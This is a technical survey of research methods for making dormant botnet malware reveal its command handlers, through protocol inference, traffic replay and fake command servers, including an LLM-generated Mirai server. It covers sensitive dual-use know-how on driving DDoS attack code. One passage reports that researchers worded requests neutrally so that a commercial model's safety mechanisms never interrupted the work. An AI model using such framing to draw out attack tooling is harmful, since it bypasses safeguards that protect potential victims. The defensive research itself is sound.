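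These scores depend on what the researchers chose to send, because they left anything they hadn't exercised out of the reference machine. Prospex can't learn a command that no session contains. To record Agobot, the researchers already had to know its commands, and they say tracing the bot under a real operator would be more realistic. This dependence on recorded commands is the method's main weakness for an analyst with a dormant bot.

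A narrow set of recordings can also produce rules that the protocol doesn't have. In the researchers' test on SMB, the Windows file-sharing protocol, requests to delete a file always came after a search, so the machine gained extra states, and its recall was 0.58. Prospex also treats any message that appears only at the end of sessions as closing the conversation. An analyst who never logged back in after logging out would get a model of Agobot in which logout is final.

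### Questioning MegaD's live servers

In *Inference and Analysis of Formal Models of Botnet Command and Control Protocols*, Cho, Babić and colleagues (2010) imitated the bot instead of the command server. They used a version of L* to send sequences of bot messages to the live command servers of MegaD, a spam botnet whose message formats earlier work had recovered. The Mealy machine they learned describes the servers' side of the conversation, with the bot's messages as inputs and the servers' replies as outputs.

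Every experiment of this kind crosses the internet and has to start from a fresh conversation, so the researchers worked to reduce the number of queries by caching (reusing answers already received) and prediction. In the toy example, an analyst who records the reaction to every message in a sequence, not just the last, can fill in all 21 entries from 15 runs, since the shorter sequences are the beginnings of longer ones.

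Prediction means filling in a likely answer without sending the query, which saves more queries but is riskier. For example, an analyst might guess that a message with no visible effect leaves the bot's state unchanged. For the toy bot, that would be right about run and delete before login but wrong about login itself, so the learner would miss the open state. Predictions therefore need checking.

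Cho and colleagues report that their techniques cut the number of queries and the time by about a factor of ten compared with classic algorithms. For MegaD, the time fell from days to hours. They checked the method on Postfix, a widely used mail server, by comparing the state machine they inferred with the published standard for email delivery. Székely and colleagues credit the work with 96% to 99% accuracy on various protocols but don't explain what that percentage measures.

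Babić's *Revolutionizing Software Security and Reliability with Grammar Inference* summarises several weaknesses that the model of MegaD exposed. One flaw let the researchers collect the botnet's spam templates from its servers, so they could update spam filters before a campaign's first message went out. The researchers also found that the mail server MegaD used in its protocol behaved differently from standard ones such as Postfix, which could help defenders spot active bots on a network.

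The researchers also proved that the botnet's servers communicated with one another over channels that the researchers could neither access nor monitor. A state machine can support this conclusion because, if one server's replies depend on what the bot previously sent to a different server, information must have passed between the two. The researchers also used the model to find the protocol's weakest links, which defenders need to know when they plan to disrupt a botnet.

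A model of the server helps an analyst expose a bot's functions only indirectly. It shows how the real server opens a conversation and what it sends after each report, which a fake command server would have to imitate, but it doesn't list the bot's handlers. If the operator has stopped using a command, no sequence of bot messages is likely to make the server send it. The method also works only while the servers are up.

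### Learning the machine from the bot alone

Babić and others from the MegaD work later combined L* with symbolic execution, which runs a program with unknown inputs and solves for the values that lead down each path. Their 2011 system, MACE, still needed a running server. *PISE* (Marcovich, Grumberg and Nakibly, 2023), a paper for a workshop on binary analysis, describes a method that needs only the bot's program, without a server, recorded traffic or prior knowledge of the message formats. The analyst still has to identify the functions that send and receive messages and write a few lines of code that locate the message when one of them runs.

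PISE uses L* to choose questions and symbolic execution to answer them. A typical question is whether a sequence of messages is possible. To answer it, PISE replaces the program's send and receive functions with its own and follows only the paths on which the program exchanges the messages in that order. If at least one path reaches the end of the sequence without the program aborting, the sequence is valid.

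PISE then follows the surviving paths to find what can come next. When the program is about to receive a message, PISE supplies one whose contents are entirely unknown and runs the program until it sends or receives again, or stops. The conditions that build up along each path describe a message the program would act on. PISE uses the solver to generate up to ten examples and keeps the bytes that are the same in all of them as the pattern for that message type. It then uses the solver to look for examples that don't fit the pattern, and loosens the pattern to include them until the solver finds no more.

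Ordinary L* needs a complete list of inputs before it starts. PISE begins with an empty list and adds each message type as it discovers it, so it can find commands that analysts have never seen an operator send. It models the whole conversation, including both the messages the bot receives and those it sends.

The main test was on Gh0st RAT, a Windows trojan that gives an operator access to the victim's screen, microphone and camera. PISE found 45 message types, 27 that the bot receives and 18 that it sends, and a state machine with 27 states. The bot accepts only 12 of the 27 incoming types at the start, and the other 15 only after another order. For example, when the operator asks for the camera, the bot sends a description of the picture format, then waits for the operator to tell it to go on before it sends any pictures. The operator can switch compression on or off only during the stream.

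The learning took 142 seconds and 45,488 queries about message sequences. Once PISE knows that a sequence is impossible, it can reject every longer sequence that begins with it, without running anything. PISE answered more than 78% of the queries this way, which left about 9,900 for the slower methods. The researchers report no differences between the learned state machine and the actual protocol.

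That result is limited because PISE never analysed the real malware. Gh0st RAT starts a new thread (a separate strand of execution) and a new connection for each command. The researchers' symbolic execution tool, angr, handles threads poorly and supports only part of the Windows interface, so they used the trojan's published source code to rewrite most of its protocol as a simpler program without threads. The test shows that the learning method can handle a protocol of this size, but gives little evidence of how long it would take on a real trojan, or whether it would finish.

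The workshop paper mentions a test on an email client without giving the result. *Protocol Inference from program executable using symbolic execution and automata learning* (Marcovich, 2022) reports that the run had not finished after several hours, though PISE had found several correct message types by then. The run was slow because the client handles its messages as text, and searching and converting text of unknown length creates a very large number of paths. Many bots, including Agobot, also use text commands.

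Another problem is that PISE counts a sequence as valid unless the program aborts, and it records only the messages exchanged, not other effects such as deleted files. The toy bot never replies or aborts, so every sequence is valid, and PISE would merge the locked and open states into one. PISE works better on a bot that disconnects after an unexpected message or answers each order in a recognisable way, as Gh0st RAT does.

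Marcovich and colleagues suggest addressing the limits of symbolic execution by running the difficult parts of the program on ordinary values and by cutting out code that doesn't affect the network traffic. They also point out that an analyst can stop the learning early. The machine will be incomplete, but the program will still accept the message types found so far.

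## Replaying captured traffic

An analyst who has recorded the traffic between a bot and its server can often resend the messages without decoding the protocol. Analysts send the server's messages to a bot in the laboratory so that it carries out the operator's orders again, and they send the bot's messages to machines on the internet to find out which ones are command servers.

Successfully replaying captured traffic to a command server is weak evidence that replay will work on a bot, and vice versa. A server has to accept newly infected machines, so its first check is often loose, and an analyst can identify it from one recognisable reply. A bot normally deals with one operator, whose password or key its author can build in, and an analyst who wants to see its handlers run has to keep the exchange going until the bot receives an order. Servers can also be strict, since some bots include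 their own network address in their first message and a server can refuse that message if it arrives from a different address.

### Finding and updating the fields that change

Some recordings can be replayed unchanged. The Code Red worm, for example, sent the same bytes in every attack. But most conversations contain values specific to one session, which the analyst has to find and update. *Protocol-Independent Adaptive Replay of Application Dialog* (Cui, Paxson and colleagues, 2006) describes RolePlayer, a tool that does this for either side of a conversation without knowing the protocol. It needs one recording, or two if the messages contain length fields.

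They explain the method with an invented protocol in which a computer asks where to find a service. Two recorded requests look like this:

| Field | First recording | Second recording |
|---|---|---|
| Message length | 19 | 16 |
| Message type | 1 | 1 |
| Transaction number | 1314 | 0300 |
| Length of computer name | 6 | 7 |
| Computer name | host01 | hosttwo |
| Length of service name | 7 | 3 |
| Service name | printer | map |

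RolePlayer starts with the values it can look up. The analyst supplies the computer and service names, and the recording contains the network addresses. RolePlayer searches for each address in several forms, such as four raw bytes or text with dots or commas. It cuts the messages at the fields it finds, because comparing whole messages byte by byte could split a name in two or mistake part of an address for a length.

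It then lines up the remaining pieces with the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, which biologists use to compare genetic sequences. The algorithm adds points for matching bytes, subtracts points for gaps, and finds the arrangement with the highest total. Suppose a match adds 2 points, a mismatch subtracts 1 and a gap subtracts 2. The best alignment of "abcdf" with "acef" then leaves a gap opposite the b and scores 3.

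The first bytes of the two requests differ by three, as do the message lengths, so RolePlayer marks that byte as a length. It recognises the two name lengths in the same way. The difference between the transaction numbers doesn't match any difference in length. They could be a cookie, which the reply must repeat, or a value that neither side checks. RolePlayer can't tell which until it is in a live conversation.

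Suppose RolePlayer is playing the server, and a client sends 1616 where the recorded request had 1314. The recorded reply also contains 1314, so RolePlayer changes it to 1616. It also replaces the recorded server's address with its own, then corrects the length fields. Short values can match by accident, so RolePlayer updates a possible cookie only if at least two of four conditions hold: it is at least four bytes long, it overlaps a field that differed between the recordings, the bytes before it match those before the original value, and the bytes after it match those after the original value.

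RolePlayer never generates a new cookie. If the side it is replaying chose a value in the original conversation, RolePlayer sends that value again, and the other side copies it back as before. Stale values therefore cause trouble mainly when the other side chose them, so whether the server or the bot is easier to replay depends on the protocol.

Cui and colleagues used RolePlayer to replay both sides of seven kinds of conversation, two of which were attacks by live worms. When RolePlayer posed as a victim of Blaster, a worm from 2003, it had to update only the worm's network address for the worm to complete all its infection steps. Randex.D, which spreads through Windows file sharing, was much harder. Its conversation contained 76 length fields and 32 cookies, so RolePlayer needed two recordings, and it updated 63 fields while playing the victim. But both worms were spreading by a fixed script,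 with no operator sending them orders. RolePlayer also assumes that the conversation is unencrypted and doesn't depend on timing, and it can't follow a conversation that branches.

### What happens when a value is out of date

Leita, Mermoud and Dacier (2005) built *ScriptGen*, a tool that can follow branches. It combines many recordings into a state machine in which each transition is a request and each state holds the server's reply. It merges similar requests by finding the bytes that stay the same and ignoring those that vary. They designed it for honeypots, decoy computers that attract attacks for researchers to study.

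For two months in 2005, a ScriptGen decoy ran on the internet next to a real system in a virtual machine. About 67% of the conversations with the decoy stopped after exactly four messages. One attacker who visited both machines exchanged 12 to 18 messages with the real system.

The cause was a single field, the process number, which a reply in the Windows file-sharing protocol must repeat from the request. The part of ScriptGen that copies such values was unfinished, and Leita and colleagues had switched it off, so the decoy sent a process number from an old recording. Clients rejected the reply and closed the connection. After this was fixed, the decoy gave several more correct replies before it went wrong near the end, probably because the recordings did not include what that attacker was doing.

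The toy bot's counter causes the same problem. An analyst who has recorded the magic string and both orders can run both handlers by replaying the three messages to a fresh copy of the bot, but the bot discards any order that is repeated or out of sequence.

To find the counter, the analyst has to compare successive orders within one session. Comparing recordings of different sessions wouldn't reveal it. The first order in every session starts with 1 and the second with 2, so that byte looks fixed when a tool lines up the sessions.

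Real bots present similar obstacles. MegaD's server requires a fresh cookie, so an analyst replaying an old message from the bot has to replace the cookie with a current one. GoldSun's server can change the key mid-session, and a bot that still has the earlier key cannot use an order recorded after the change. Replaying the whole session solves this if the recording includes the order to change the key.

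Encryption doesn't always prevent replay. If the key is fixed, or depends only on the server's messages, an analyst can replay the server's side from the beginning and the bot will decrypt the old orders correctly, even if the analyst can't read them. But if the key also depends on a random number that the bot generates for each session, the old orders decrypt to nonsense, and recording more traffic won't help.

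### Replaying the server's side to malware

*Towards Network Containment in Malware Analysis Systems* (Graziano, Leita and Balzarotti, 2012) applies ScriptGen to malware in a sandbox. The aim is to repeat an experiment after the malware's servers have gone, without sending harmful traffic to the internet. The system, Mozzie, records the malware's network traffic while it runs with an internet connection, then builds a separate ScriptGen state machine for each network address and port the malware contacts.

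When the malware runs again, Mozzie intercepts its connections and answers from these state machines. If a message matches no transition, Mozzie connects to the real server, resends the malware's earlier messages to bring the server to the same point, and forwards the new message. It then relays traffic in both directions and uses the new exchange to improve its model. Mozzie thus replays traffic to both the malware and the server. Replaying to the server would fail on a protocol like MegaD's if the new connection came with a new cookie.

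Some malware contacts a different address on every run because its operators keep changing the address behind a domain name. Mozzie would then have only one recording per address, too few to learn from. Graziano and colleagues therefore rewrote the recordings so that the domain name always resolved to the same address.

The Mozzie experiments covered ten malware samples. For five of them, the experiments used old traffic recordings of different variants of the same malware, taken from a public sandbox service. For the other five, the malware was run repeatedly and the model was improved after each run. A test succeeded if Mozzie could answer all the malware's traffic in five runs in a row.

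Mozzie succeeded with nine of the ten samples. It needed between 4 and 25 recordings, with an average of 14 over all ten. Two of the successes were bots that took orders over chat networks, which needed 12 and 15 recordings. Mozzie failed with Koobface, a web-based bot whose domain names and their addresses kept changing, and reached only 72% containment.

Mozzie needed many of the recordings to learn DNS, the standard system for looking up internet addresses. A DNS reply has to repeat a number from the request, and Mozzie needed at least six examples to learn this. With few examples, two random numbers may share a digit in the same position by chance, and ScriptGen then treats that digit as fixed. The sample that needed only four recordings made no DNS requests. A tool with a ready-made DNS server would need fewer recordings for the other samples.

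ScriptGen also has settings that control how readily it merges messages, and the best values depend on the protocol. Graziano and colleagues tuned these settings in advance for four common protocols. One sample used its own binary protocol, so they had to repeat the tuning, which can take several hours. Poorly chosen settings would still work but would require more recordings.

Fourteen runs are too many for a service that receives tens of thousands of new samples a day. But most new samples are repackaged versions of known malware, and a model built from one version should work for others that behave the same way. An analyst could therefore study a newly found variant after its server had disappeared, as long as someone had recorded an earlier variant's traffic while the server was up.

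Mozzie works on traffic outside the malware, so it can't model encrypted protocols. Graziano and colleagues suggest moving Mozzie inside the sandbox, where it could intercept messages before the malware encrypts them and after it decrypts them. Malware that chooses its actions at random also requires many more recordings, because the recordings have to include each choice.

### Orders that nobody recorded

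Graziano and colleagues point out that Mozzie can keep a sample running without outside contact while many of the sample's commands remain unknown. They limited each run to five minutes and counted unanswered messages, not handlers. If the operator sent only keep-alive messages during the recordings, Mozzie could reproduce the conversation perfectly and the bot would do nothing beyond exchanging those messages.

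This is a serious limit because recordings of orders are scarce. Almost none of the newly found bots that Davanian and Faloutsos ran received an order to attack, so most recordings of such bots' traffic would be useless for studying attack code.

An analyst can get somewhat more from a recording by changing an order's arguments. In one of RolePlayer's tests, Cui and colleagues replaced the file name in a recorded download with another file's name and received that other file. An analyst could do the same to make the toy bot run a different program. Changing the command number is riskier, because each command may expect different arguments. An analyst can turn the toy bot's "run" into "delete" by changing one byte, but only because both commands take a name in the same place, and the analyst has to know that command 2 exists.

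### Using a bot's messages to find its servers

Alam and colleagues built BotScan to search for live command servers by replaying the bot's side of the traffic. They collected 1,842 recent malware samples for routers, cameras and similar devices, ran each one for at least three hours, and picked out its traffic to its command server. They then connected to the same server from another address and sent the bot's recorded messages.

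A protocol counts as fixed if the server responds to captured messages replayed unchanged, and as custom if it responds only after simple edits to them. For example, a greeting from Gafgyt, one of the most common families of such malware, may contain the infected device's address and processor type. All other protocols count as obfuscated, because their messages are encrypted or disguised differently on each run.

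| Family | Samples | Fixed | Custom | Obfuscated | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai | 1,347 | 73% | 4% | 3% | 20% |
| Gafgyt | 368 | 37% | 35% | 2% | 26% |
| Tsunami | 43 | 0% | 21% | 12% | 67% |
| Hajime | 31 | 0% | 58% | 0% | 42% |
| Kaiji | 19 | 0% | 0% | 16% | 84% |
| Mozi | 12 | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Unidentified | 22 | 0% | 11% | 16% | 73% |
| All | 1,842 | 61% | 11% | 3% | 25% |

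Replay therefore worked for 72% of the samples and failed for 3%. The other 25% were inconclusive because the malware didn't run properly or got no useful response from its server. The true success rate lies between 72% and 97%, depending on how many of the inconclusive samples replay would have worked for. The 3% may be slightly too high, because the obfuscated group would also include any bot whose server happened not to answer the second time.

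The overall figure mostly reflects Mirai, which accounts for almost three-quarters of the samples. Replay did not work for any Kaiji samples, though most of those results were inconclusive. About 15% of all samples used encryption, but for most of these (9.25% of the total) the encrypted messages were identical on every run, so BotScan could replay them without decrypting them. Alam and colleagues suggest that stronger encryption would take operators effort and use more of a small device's limited power.

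To search for servers, BotScan checks which ports are open at an address and tries up to 20 of them, starting with those that command servers have used most often. It waits five seconds in case the server sends a message first, then sends the recorded messages in their original order and timing. It counts only replies that resemble a known message from a command server.

Replay is much faster and cheaper than running the malware again for every address. BotScan took 0.65 seconds per probe, while C2Miner, which runs the malware and redirects its traffic to the suspected server, took nearly 29 seconds. Alam and colleagues estimate that ten million probes would take 15 hours and cost about $5 with BotScan, compared with 304 days and $2,330 with C2Miner.

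Even so, the internet is too large to search completely, so BotScan concentrates on addresses near known servers. Blocks of 256 addresses with a known Mirai server contained about two on average, or 0.75% of their addresses. Blocks 16 times larger contained only about 2.4 on average, so searching much further away gains little. In a test on 2.5 million addresses, BotScan found 33 new servers with a million probes. The best alternative, which searched the blocks around known servers and then chose others at random, found 17.

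### How far to trust the servers BotScan found

Alam and colleagues tested BotScan on 528 known command servers and 800 harmless ones. It recognised 74.8% of the command servers, and 98.8% of the machines it flagged were command servers, which implies about five false alarms among the 800 harmless machines. A real search covers far more harmless machines. In the first of two searches, about 27,700 addresses had an open port. At the same error rate, they would produce about 170 false alarms, a large number compared with the 382 servers that BotScan reported.

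The real number is probably lower. The harmless test machines included honeypots and services that tend to echo whatever they receive, so they were a harder test than average. VirusTotal, which collects the verdicts of many security companies, listed 300 of the 382 addresses as malicious. The researchers inspected by hand the 64 that didn't appear in any of three threat databases and found traffic typical of the malware families concerned.

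The second search, the 20-day test of how reliably servers respond, covered 38 of the same address blocks and found another 514 servers. This brought the total to 896, of which 112 were missing from all three databases. However, Alam and colleagues count any device that helps new bots join a botnet as a command server. About half of the 382 servers found in the first search belonged to Mozi and Hajime, which have no central server.

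The median response rate of one probe in ten also comes from the second search. The researchers included only servers that answered at least once in about ten rounds, so one in ten was roughly the lowest possible rate, and about half the servers must have had it. Any server that answered less often would probably be missing from the data. The low median could mean that servers rarely answered, or that they answered reliably but were up for only a day or two. BotScan was still finding new servers on the last day, which fits either explanation.

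If each probe independently had a 10% chance of getting an answer, ten probes would still miss a server 35% of the time, and an analyst would need 22 probes to reduce that to 10%. A server's failure to answer a replayed greeting is therefore poor evidence that the bot's protocol resists replay.

BotScan stops when a server replies, and Alam and colleagues never carried out a command, so their 72% doesn't measure how many bots would obey recorded orders. A fixed protocol is still encouraging for replaying orders, because a bot that sends the same messages on every run gives the server no new value that its orders would have to match. But the bot could keep a counter, like the toy bot, or check the time, and the researchers did not send the bots recorded orders to find out.

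## Writing a fake command server, by hand and with a language model

A fake command server builds each message itself, so it can send any order the analyst knows how to write, whereas a replayed recording can only repeat orders that an operator once sent. The analyst needs to know the message format and the command numbers, and has to keep the bot communicating with the server long enough to send the orders.

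The work follows the order in which the bot runs. The analyst redirects the bot's connection to the fake server, satisfies its start-up checks, completes the handshake and keeps the session alive. The analyst then sends one command at a time and records what each one does. This happens in an isolated network, where an attack command can reach only machines the analyst controls.

### Redirecting the connection and passing the start-up checks

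The bot connects to the address its author gave it, so the analyst must redirect that connection to the fake server. It is usually better to do this by changing the network around the bot than by editing the address inside the program, which would work but alters the sample under study.

Hasui, Matsugaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted Generation of Pseudo-C2 Servers for IoT Malware Dynamic Analysis*, used three settings on the infected machine to connect Mirai to their fake server. They gave the machine a route to the stored address, because otherwise the operating system would have dropped the bot's packets immediately. They rewrote the destination of those packets so that they arrived at the fake server. When their sample started, it also contacted Google's public DNS server and stopped running if it got no answer, so they sent that traffic to the fake server too, which returned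 a suitable reply.

If a bot finds its command server by domain name, the analyst has to redirect that name to another address. *CnCHunter* (Davanian, Darki and Faloutsos) describes a tool that connects old bots to suspected command servers, and it redirects domain names by editing the infected machine's hosts file, which lists known names and their addresses. A bot that sends its own DNS queries skips that file, so the analyst has to run a DNS server that returns the fake server's address.

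The analyst may not know which of the bot's connections goes to its command server, especially if the bot is also scanning for victims. CnCHunter scores each address by dividing the number of times the bot tried it by the number of times the bot used the same port for any address. Suppose a bot tries its command server 40 times on port 6000 and 2,000 other addresses once each on port 23. The command server scores 40/40, or 1, and each of the others scores 1/2,000. If the command server also used port 23, it would score 40/2,040, still 40 times the score of any other address. One weakness of the ratio is that a single connection on a port the bot uses for nothing else also scores 1. In a test on 100 samples, Davanian and colleagues got 90% running and found command servers with 92% precision.

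Some bots check whether they are running on the right kind of device or in a sandbox. *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (2026) describes a framework in which a language model writes rules to get malware past such checks, over repeated runs, until hidden behaviour appears. The framework complements a fake server, because a bot that has passed every check still needs commands from a server.

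### The handshake and the session

The toy bot makes no start-up checks, and its handshake is a single message, the magic string. If the fake server sends that string and the first order back to back, the bot may read both at once, because a network connection doesn't mark where each message ends and the bot reads up to 64 bytes at a time. The bot then compares the combined text with the magic string, finds extra characters and discards everything. It stays locked, so every later order fails too. The server can usually avoid this by padding each message with zeros to 64 bytes.

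The server also has to keep its own copy of the bot's counter and send the magic string again each time the counter returns to zero.

The two copies can get out of sync, for example if two unpadded orders arrive in one read and the bot treats them as one. The analyst can recover without restarting the bot by having the server send 255 messages whose first bytes run from 1 to 255, each with a meaningless command number such as 9. The bot ignores them until one matches its counter, then accepts that message and all the later ones without running anything, until its counter returns to zero and it is locked. If the bot was already locked, it ignores all 255 and stays locked. In both cases, the magic string then unlocks it.

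Real bots often rely on keep-alive messages as well, and may drop the connection if none arrive. A server that completes the handshake but doesn't send these messages may lose the bot before the analyst types the first command.

### Sending one command at a time

An analyst who sends several commands in quick succession can't tell which one created a new file or opened a new connection. It is safer to send one command, save the records and restore the infected machine to its earlier state before sending the next. If the bot accepts a command only after others, the analyst has to send those first and record their effects separately.

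Each command also needs something to act on. For the toy bot, the analyst would set up the machine with a harmless Program.exe that writes a line to a log and a File.doc for the bot to delete.

Bots also act without orders, as Mirai does when it scans for victims, so the analyst needs a baseline. To record what the bot does without orders, the analyst can run a session in which the server completes the handshake and then sends only keep-alive messages.

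The recording tools have to run where the bot can't detect or stop them. In *Towards a Systematic Analysis of IoT Malware*, Darki (2020) recorded system calls from inside the kernel, because some bots quit when they find the usual tracing program attached to them. He captured network traffic outside the emulated device, because other bots shut down any monitoring program they find. He labeled the traffic with simple rules, such as counting more than 50 packets a second to one address as a flood. On a test set of 300 samples, the flood rules had 100% precision and 99% recall.

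### General simulators and servers for one family

Analysts don't always need to write a server. INetSim and FakeNet-NG are free programs that imitate ordinary internet services, such as DNS, web and mail, for malware in a closed network. They may be enough for a bot that only tests its internet connection or downloads a file from the web.

But on their own they don't implement any bot's private protocol, so the toy bot would stay locked and GoldSun would reject the web page it received. An analyst can extend FakeNet-NG with custom replies, but writing them takes the same knowledge of the protocol as writing a server.

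Virus Bulletin (2020) reports on a talk about a mock command server for a single malware family, OSX.Dacls, which infects macOS. Scott Knight of the security company Carbon Black explained how he and his colleagues build such servers to make simulated attacks more realistic, then used one to control an infected Mac. The report shows that the approach works on a real trojan, but it doesn't list the commands he sent, so it's unclear how much of the trojan the server exposed.

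In *BugSleep network protocol reversing* (2024), an analyst writing as raw-data gives a fuller account. BugSleep is a Windows backdoor that the security company Check Point described that July. The analyst couldn't find a recording of its traffic with a live server, so they worked out the protocol from the program and wrote a server from scratch. BugSleep was a good choice for a first attempt because its author hadn't disguised the code and its encryption only shifts each byte by a fixed amount.

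When BugSleep starts, it sends the computer name and username, then waits for a reply. It ignores the reply's contents but shuts down if the reply is three bytes or shorter. A general simulator that sent any longer greeting might therefore get through the check-in by luck, but it would then be unable to send an order.

The analyst took the commands in turn. The first makes BugSleep send a file to the server, the second makes it save a file from the server, and the third opens a remote command prompt. Files sent with the second command kept arriving with bytes missing. After some corrections to the way the server split the file, only the last four bytes were still missing. The analyst found the cause in BugSleep's code, which writes four bytes fewer to disk than it receives. This could be a bug or could match something the real server does. The analyst's server adds four spare bytes at the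 end so that BugSleep saves the whole file.

The analyst had expected a simple file transfer from reading the handler, and found the fault only by running the handler with the fake server. But the work was slow, the remote prompt was unstable, and the work covered only three of BugSleep's ten or 11 commands, so the other handlers did not run.

### How many samples one server can handle

Writing a server by hand is more worthwhile if it works for a whole family. Davanian and colleagues tested this on 1,951 samples from 2017 to 2020. They wrote an imitation server and counted how many samples of each family could talk to it without changes. It worked for all 402 Mirai samples, 99.5% of 1,451 Gafgyt samples and 69.5% of 98 Tsunami samples. Protocols within a family therefore change little, although talking to a server is a weaker result than carrying out its orders. The test also included only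 families for which the researchers had many samples.

Darki's platform, RIoTMAN, extends this approach to unfamiliar samples. It starts by running a bot on an ordinary emulated device, then repeatedly works out what went wrong, changes the environment and runs the bot again. If the bot needs a missing library or settings file, RIoTMAN looks for it in a collection of more than 5,000 files, mostly taken from router and camera firmware. If the collection doesn't have the file, RIoTMAN creates a dummy, which is sometimes enough. For example, one bot read a list of words only to generate its nickname, so any text would work. In another case, the bot started properly on the fourth run, got a network connection on the fifth and carried out a command to scan for victims on the sixth.

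RIoTMAN then chooses a server. Darki read 174 pieces of malware source code and wrote servers for five families: Lizkebab, Gafgyt, Kaiten, Remaiten and Mirai. RIoTMAN looks for telltale words in the bot's first messages, and if it finds none, it tries all five servers. As a last resort, it sends the bot's own message back, which Darki doesn't count as success. RIoTMAN adapts the environment and the choice of server to the bot, but it doesn't work out new protocols.

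Trying every server helps because sample labels are unreliable. Darki found 294 bots that used the protocol of a different family from the one VirusTotal's labels suggested. His platform got 98% of the Tsunami samples to obey an order, compared with the 69.5% that could talk to the single server in the CnCHunter test, though the two sample sets may differ.

### What RIoTMAN's 79% means

Hasui and colleagues report that RIoTMAN got about 79% of 3,024 samples to the point of attacking or spreading. The thesis gives the same percentage, 2,291 of 2,885 samples, but counts a sample as a success if it obeys at least one order, even an order to shut itself down.

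| Type of order | Samples that obeyed | Share of all 2,885 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 2,031 | 70% |
| Scan for victims | 1,842 | 64% |
| Report status or change settings | 1,750 | 61% |
| Stop an attack or shut down | 1,684 | 58% |

The share that attacked or spread was therefore between 70% and 79%. The thesis doesn't give the overlap between the two groups, which is needed for an exact figure.

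The later conference paper on RIoTMAN may have used a stricter test. Lecture slides by Hesselman, Lastdrager and colleagues (2022), in *Lecture #5*, summarise it as requiring new traffic or behaviour in response to instructions, with the connection staying up. A bot that merely shut down would presumably fail. According to the slides, the paper left out botnets that use encryption, have no central server or communicate over IPv6. The 79% therefore applies to the bots whose servers are easiest to imitate.

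The thesis gives inconsistent counts of activated samples, meaning those that sent at least one network packet. One table lists 2,688 of the 2,885 samples (93%) as activated, but the text elsewhere reports that all but one were. If the table is right, about 85% of the activated samples went on to obey an order.

These figures count a sample as a success if it obeys a single order, so they don't measure coverage. They do show that a fake server can settle whether a suspicious program is malicious. When Darki submitted the samples to VirusTotal, no engine flagged 173 of them, yet 131 of those obeyed orders from his servers.

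### Generating the server with a language model

Darki's five servers are based on source code that had leaked or that its authors had published. When a bot uses a changed protocol, someone has to read the program and write a new server. Hasui and colleagues used a language model for both tasks.

They began with Ghidra, a free tool for static analysis. A connecting program called GhidraMCP lets a language model retrieve the reconstructed source code one function at a time. The model uses this code to write a specification. The specification describes the connection, including the server's address and the bytes that open the handshake. It also gives the layout of messages, such as where the length field is and the byte order of numbers, and lists each attack's number and arguments.

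In a separate step, the model writes a Python server from this document. The instructions require the server to follow the specification strictly, log every message and convert attack names in ordinary language into the right numbers. Because the steps are separate, the analyst can check a readable document before anything runs.

Hasui and colleagues first tried models they could run on their own machines, including Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, so that samples would stay confidential. These models often invented values. The researchers then switched to Anthropic's commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 for the first experiment and Opus 4.7 for the second. They worded the request neutrally, as extracting a program's communication details, and the models' safety mechanisms never interrupted the work.

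The first experiment used Mirai, whose leaked source code let the researchers check the model's answers. They checked 20 items: four details of the connection, five parts of the layout of an order, and 11 attack numbers, one of which Mirai doesn't use. The model got all 20 right. It also found the keep-alive message and how often to send it, which were not among the 20.

### Seven of ten attacks

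The researchers then ran the generated server in a closed network of three virtual machines, one each for the server, the bot and the target. They sent an order for each of Mirai's ten attack types and recorded ten seconds of each attack. An attack counted as fully reproduced if it ran to the end and its packets had the same structure as those sent under the original server.

| Attack | Result | What it needs from the network |
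|---|---|---|
| SYN, ACK, three UDP floods and two GRE floods | Fully reproduced | Only a target address |
| TCP STOMP flood | Connection attempts only | A target that accepts the connection |
| DNS flood | No attack packets seen | A DNS server that answers |
| HTTP flood | No attack packets seen | A web server that answers |

Hasui and colleagues attribute all three failures to the test network, not to the generated server. For STOMP this is convincing, because the bot tried to open a connection to the target and so must have accepted the order. For the DNS and HTTP floods it is plausible but untested, and a mistake in the arguments of those two orders could also have produced silence. They point out that the same three attacks failed in their second experiment, but a repeated mistake in the server would produce the same pattern. They could have settled this by adding a DNS server and a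 web server, which the general simulators supply, or by sending the same orders from the original server on the same network. They plan to add the missing services.

Between eight and ten of the ten handlers ran at least once. The STOMP handler evidently ran, and the other two may have run and given up when nothing answered. The full-reproduction figure of seven is therefore a stricter measure than coverage. It is also hard to compare with Darki's results, since he lists only four attack functions for Mirai, apparently grouped by protocol.

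The abstract published with the paper in August 2026 adds a comparison of traffic volumes. Hasui and colleagues report that attacks under the generated server produced between 82.9% and 126.6% of the traffic they produced under the original server, with an average of 100.1%. The paper doesn't give the underlying measurements, so readers can't see which attacks differed or whether the researchers repeated any runs.

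The average is so close to 100% partly because high and low values cancel out. It is also weak evidence about the server, because once the bot has accepted an order, the bot's own code produces the traffic, at a speed that depends largely on the machine. The differences probably come mostly from ordinary variation between short runs. Packet structure is better evidence of whether the server sent the right order.

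### Did the model already know the answers?

The model may have learned the bot's published source code in training, as in SEMPRE's test on Mirai. Hasui and colleagues therefore built a variant with a different magic number, encryption key and server address, and with random values for all ten attack numbers, and analysed it in a fresh session. The model reported every new value correctly, and the server it generated reproduced the same seven attacks. The researchers conclude that the model was not guessing from prior knowledge.

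The attack numbers are the best evidence for this, because a model can't recall numbers that someone has just made up. Even if it had found the ten numbers in the program and matched them to the ten attacks at random, it would have had a one in 3,628,800 chance of getting every pair right. The model must have read at least these values from the variant.

The other changes are less informative. The encryption key listed for the variant is the one that Darki gives as Mirai's original key, so a model could have recalled it. The port stayed the same. The researchers changed the server address but at first left the old one somewhere in the program, and the model reported the old one. They explain that the model had correctly decrypted what was there, but a model reciting the public source code would have given the same answer. Only the corrected variant, for which the model reported the new address,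 distinguishes decryption from recall.

The magic number raises a more serious doubt. The model couldn't find the variant's new value at first, because GhidraMCP had no way to read raw bytes at a given place in the program. The model found the number after the researchers added tools to read raw bytes, read text, and list the program's sections. But it had reported the original magic number correctly in the first experiment. The paper introduces the extra tools as a response to the failure on the variant, so the first experiment may not have had them. If it didn't, the model may well have supplied the original number from memory. One of the 20 correct items would then be evidence of recall, and others might be too.

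Hasui and colleagues also emphasize the unused attack number. They argue that a model filling in a sequence would have invented an attack for it. But the published source code skips the same number, so a model that had memorized the code would also have skipped it.

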